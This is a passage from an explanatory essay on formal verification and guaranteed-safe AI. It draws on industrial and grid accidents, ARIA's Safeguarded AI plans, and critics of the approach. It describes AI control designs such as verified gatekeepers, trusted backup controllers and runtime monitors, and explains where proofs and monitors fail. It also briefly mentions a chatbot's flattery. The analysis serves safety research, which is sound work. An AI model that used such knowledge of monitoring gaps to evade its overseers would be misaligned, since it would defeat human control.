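The landing at Warsaw shows the need for rules about relations between variables, in this case the comparison that the cockpit instruments did not make:

G [ landing → distance needed to stop ≤ runway remaining ]

The arrow means that if the first is true, the second must be true. If the relation fails while the aircraft is still in the air, the crew must climb away.

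For the Mars Polar Lander, the specification had to judge an action, stopping the engines, by its context. That takes two rules:

G [ engines stop → lander is on the ground ]

G [ lander is on the ground → engines stop within 0.05 seconds ]

Neither property is enough alone, because a program that never stopped the engines would satisfy the first, and one that stopped them at once, high above Mars, would satisfy the second. The wording also matters. If the engineers had written "the touchdown flag is set" instead of "the lander is on the ground", the faulty program would have passed, because it stopped the engines only when the flag was set.

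A specification can also refer to something that no instrument measures, such as the unreacted material at Griesheim, by requiring safety for every amount that the readings do not rule out:

G [ temperature + u × adiabatic rise ≤ permitted maximum, for every unreacted fraction u consistent with the readings so far ]

The reactor ran at 80 °C, and the adiabatic rise was about 100 °C. Suppose the permitted maximum was 110 °C. Late in the feed, a verifier with only the thermometer reading could not rule out that nothing had reacted. The worst case would then be 180 °C, so the verifier would have to reject even a normal batch. If a record of heating and cooling showed that between 5% and 15% was unreacted, the worst case would be 95 °C and the batch could continue. On the night of the accident, the same record would have indicated that a much larger fraction was unreacted, and the rule would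 have stopped the feed. Such a specification therefore shows engineers which extra measurements they need.

Some rules make sense only for the whole system. Moerdijk needed both of these:

G [ liquid level is high → vent is closed ]

G [ gas is forming → some outlet is open ]

If the vent is the only outlet, no control program can obey both rules when the level is high and gas is forming. A verifier checking both rules together could detect this conflict before the plant is built, but separate checks of the trip and the vent would miss it.

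Rules for a whole system can also be easier to write than rules for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, but nobody can give a complete formal definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) likewise treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who use the AI and the conditions they work in.

Finally, a specification should state its assumptions, and somebody or something should watch them while the system runs. At Talerddig, the signalling engineers could have stated the braking rate they relied on, with a second rule for when a train falls short of it:

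G [ braking under full pressure is weaker than assumed → emergency sanding starts within 2 seconds ]

(The two seconds are invented.) Leveson's leading indicators apply the same idea to organisations.

### Rules for AI agents

The same forms could apply to an AI agent that writes a company's code. For example, part of Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control could become a what-if rule that, at every moment, the staff could undo the agent's latest changes within ten minutes if they decided to. Nobody would have to list every harmful change in advance, but the world model would have to cover the backups, access rights and people on duty, as well as the code.

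The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on another kind of counterfactual rule. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), which sets out the agency's plans, gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with the AI doing nothing. Suppose the risk of a blackout this month is 0.10% without any maintenance and 0.12% with the AI's maintenance schedule. A rule that allowed an increase of up to 0.05 percentage points would accept the schedule. The comparison depends on the period, though, because a power line that nobody maintains becomes more likely to fail next year. A rule like this also permits an AI to stand by during an emergency, because doing nothing is the baseline.

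For a general-purpose chatbot, even a level 3 specification is hard to write. Habli explains that developers often choose not to tie such a model to one purpose, which leaves engineers without concrete requirements to test. For example, whether GPT-4o's flattery is harmful depends on the user's plans and state of mind, and no formula for that exists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the proposal, accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots but recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well.

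### A valid proof about the wrong plant

A rule that an outlet must be open whenever gas is forming would not have prevented the explosion at Moerdijk if it had been checked against the engineers' own world model. They believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, so in their model no gas would have formed during the warm-up. The rule would have held whether the vent was open or closed, and the verifier would have issued a valid proof.

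The specification and the proof in this example are both correct, but the proof holds only relative to the world model, which contains an error. A stricter rule that some outlet must always be open would have protected the plant, but the engineers would have had little reason to pay for a second outlet. A proof would also have failed to protect the plant at Seveso, because nobody in 1976 could have included the weak reaction in a model.

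Even the grid operators' what-if rule, the (N-1) criterion, depends on its model. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations, the grid had met the (N-1) criterion all morning.

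Operators had damped oscillations in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage, which at that stage stayed within its operating range. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 MW disconnected near Granada. About 20 seconds later, generators supplying another 1,655 MW disconnected in two steps. Many generators help hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher, and the higher voltage made more generators disconnect as a protective measure. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29.

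ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Most wind and solar plants did not adjust to the voltage, some conventional generators gave less help controlling it than the rules required, and some equipment disconnected when it should have stayed on. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so its limit was close to the voltage at which generators disconnect.

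A what-if calculation can reveal a cascade like this only if its model includes how the generators really behave. If the model assumes that a generator will stay connected at a voltage where its actual settings would disconnect it, the calculation will show the grid surviving a trip that it would not survive in reality.

### The cost of an uncertain model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how far doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system will then satisfy its specification throughout with a probability of at least

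(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A flawless proof based on a model that is 99.9% reliable at each step guarantees only a 37% chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without a violation.

The proof doesn't justify claiming a chance above 37%, but the true chance may be much higher, because most errors in a model do no harm. For example, a grid model could be slightly wrong every day without causing a blackout.

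The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays at or below ε at every step, whatever happened at earlier steps. If the engineers know only the average chance of an error at each step, they must allow for the possibility that two errors never occur in the same run. The guarantee is then 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

The next table shows three ways to improve on 37%.

| Change | ε | n | Guaranteed probability |
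|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% |
| A model 100 times as reliable | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 99% |
| A much shorter period | 0.001 | 10 | 99% |
| A monitor that catches 90% of the model's errors in time | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 90% |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a short period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. Short periods make each proof easier, but they do not by themselves make long-term use safer, because 100 periods of ten steps are still 1,000 steps, and the guarantees multiply to the same 37%. Safety improves only if the engineers use each break to find and correct errors in the model.

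*In response to critiques* describes a design that makes better use of short periods. An advanced AI runs the system, with a simpler, trusted controller as backup. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the trusted controller could still rescue the system, rather than proving that the AI will always be safe. In the earlier braking example, an AI driving the vehicle could take any action, provided that full braking would still stop the vehicle in time after the AI's next two moves. This is also a what-if rule, and it would fail on ice for the same reason as other what-if rules.

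Someone must also supply a value for ε. Engineers can estimate it for errors they have seen before, such as errors in demand forecasts, but they have no basis for an estimate when a reaction is unknown. The staff at Moerdijk would probably have put it close to zero.

### Is a guarantee about a model worth having?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make the landing software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore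 cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

He is also sceptical of a proposal to prove that DNA-making machines cannot produce anything dangerous. He says scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

*In response to critiques* argues that safety does not require exact prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as cautious speed limits forbid some safe driving. The paper is right that exact prediction is unnecessary, but its test covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that somebody could also insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A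 cautious model can establish safety only if it includes every route that matters, which is the same difficulty an unknown reaction creates.

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also objects that modern AI models are far too large to verify, though this matters less when the verifier checks only the AI's plans, as it does for the power lines. He still wants formal verification to be one of several approaches to AI safety, as do Dalrymple and colleagues.

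Their main reply to such criticism is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage. If engineers had been required to write "ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst" in a formal model, a reviewer could have asked for the evidence and found a test from 1977 on a different catalyst. But people write down only the assumptions they notice. A model that simply listed the known reactions would have contained the same error, with no explicit statement for a reviewer to question.

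Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that accurate world models are possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for deliberate harm by an AI but much less so for accidents, because nobody needs to understand a reaction to set it off.

Leveson has a different doubt, about checking safety after the design is complete. By then, she says, modern systems are too complex to check thoroughly, and correcting a bad requirement can be so expensive that the whole project fails, which puts people under pressure not to find serious problems. She cites the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The official report found that the safety work had aimed to show the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous features.

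A mathematical proof is harder to slant than a written safety argument, but the same pressure could influence which specification and model developers choose. If a finished AI fails a strict rule, its developer may be tempted to relax the rule. Leveson's advice to identify the safety constraints first fits the guaranteed-safe approach, as long as engineers write the specification before they build the system. Finding those constraints remains essential because a verifier, like an ordinary test, cannot detect errors in the requirements it checks against.

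### Checking the world against the model

ARIA's plans have moved closer to the critics' views. The agency began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann, the programme's director, writes that AI has since advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement has become less likely. The agency has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dickson's objection is weakest because the system being verified is made of symbols.

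Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must examine carefully. The programme is therefore developing tools that search for hidden assumptions and for cases where a specification permits something its writers did not intend. For the power lines, such a tool might show the engineers the two-line schedule so they could check whether they had meant to allow it. It would help less with ethylbenzene if the AI had learned its chemistry from the same documents as the engineers.

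Ammann also proposes comparing observations with the world model's predictions while a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues had earlier suggested a similar check, with a backup system that takes over if the observations and the model disagree. Like Hotelling's T², such a monitor can detect a danger that nobody has foreseen, but it can also take account of what the operators have just done.

Monitoring would not always work. In Spain, only about half a minute passed between the first large disconnection and the blackout. At Moerdijk, a monitor would have had no readings from the hot spots, and the unsteady flows of a normal restart might have set off many false alarms. But at Griesheim, a monitor with a model of the normal reaction could have detected that the reactor needed heating when it should have needed cooling.
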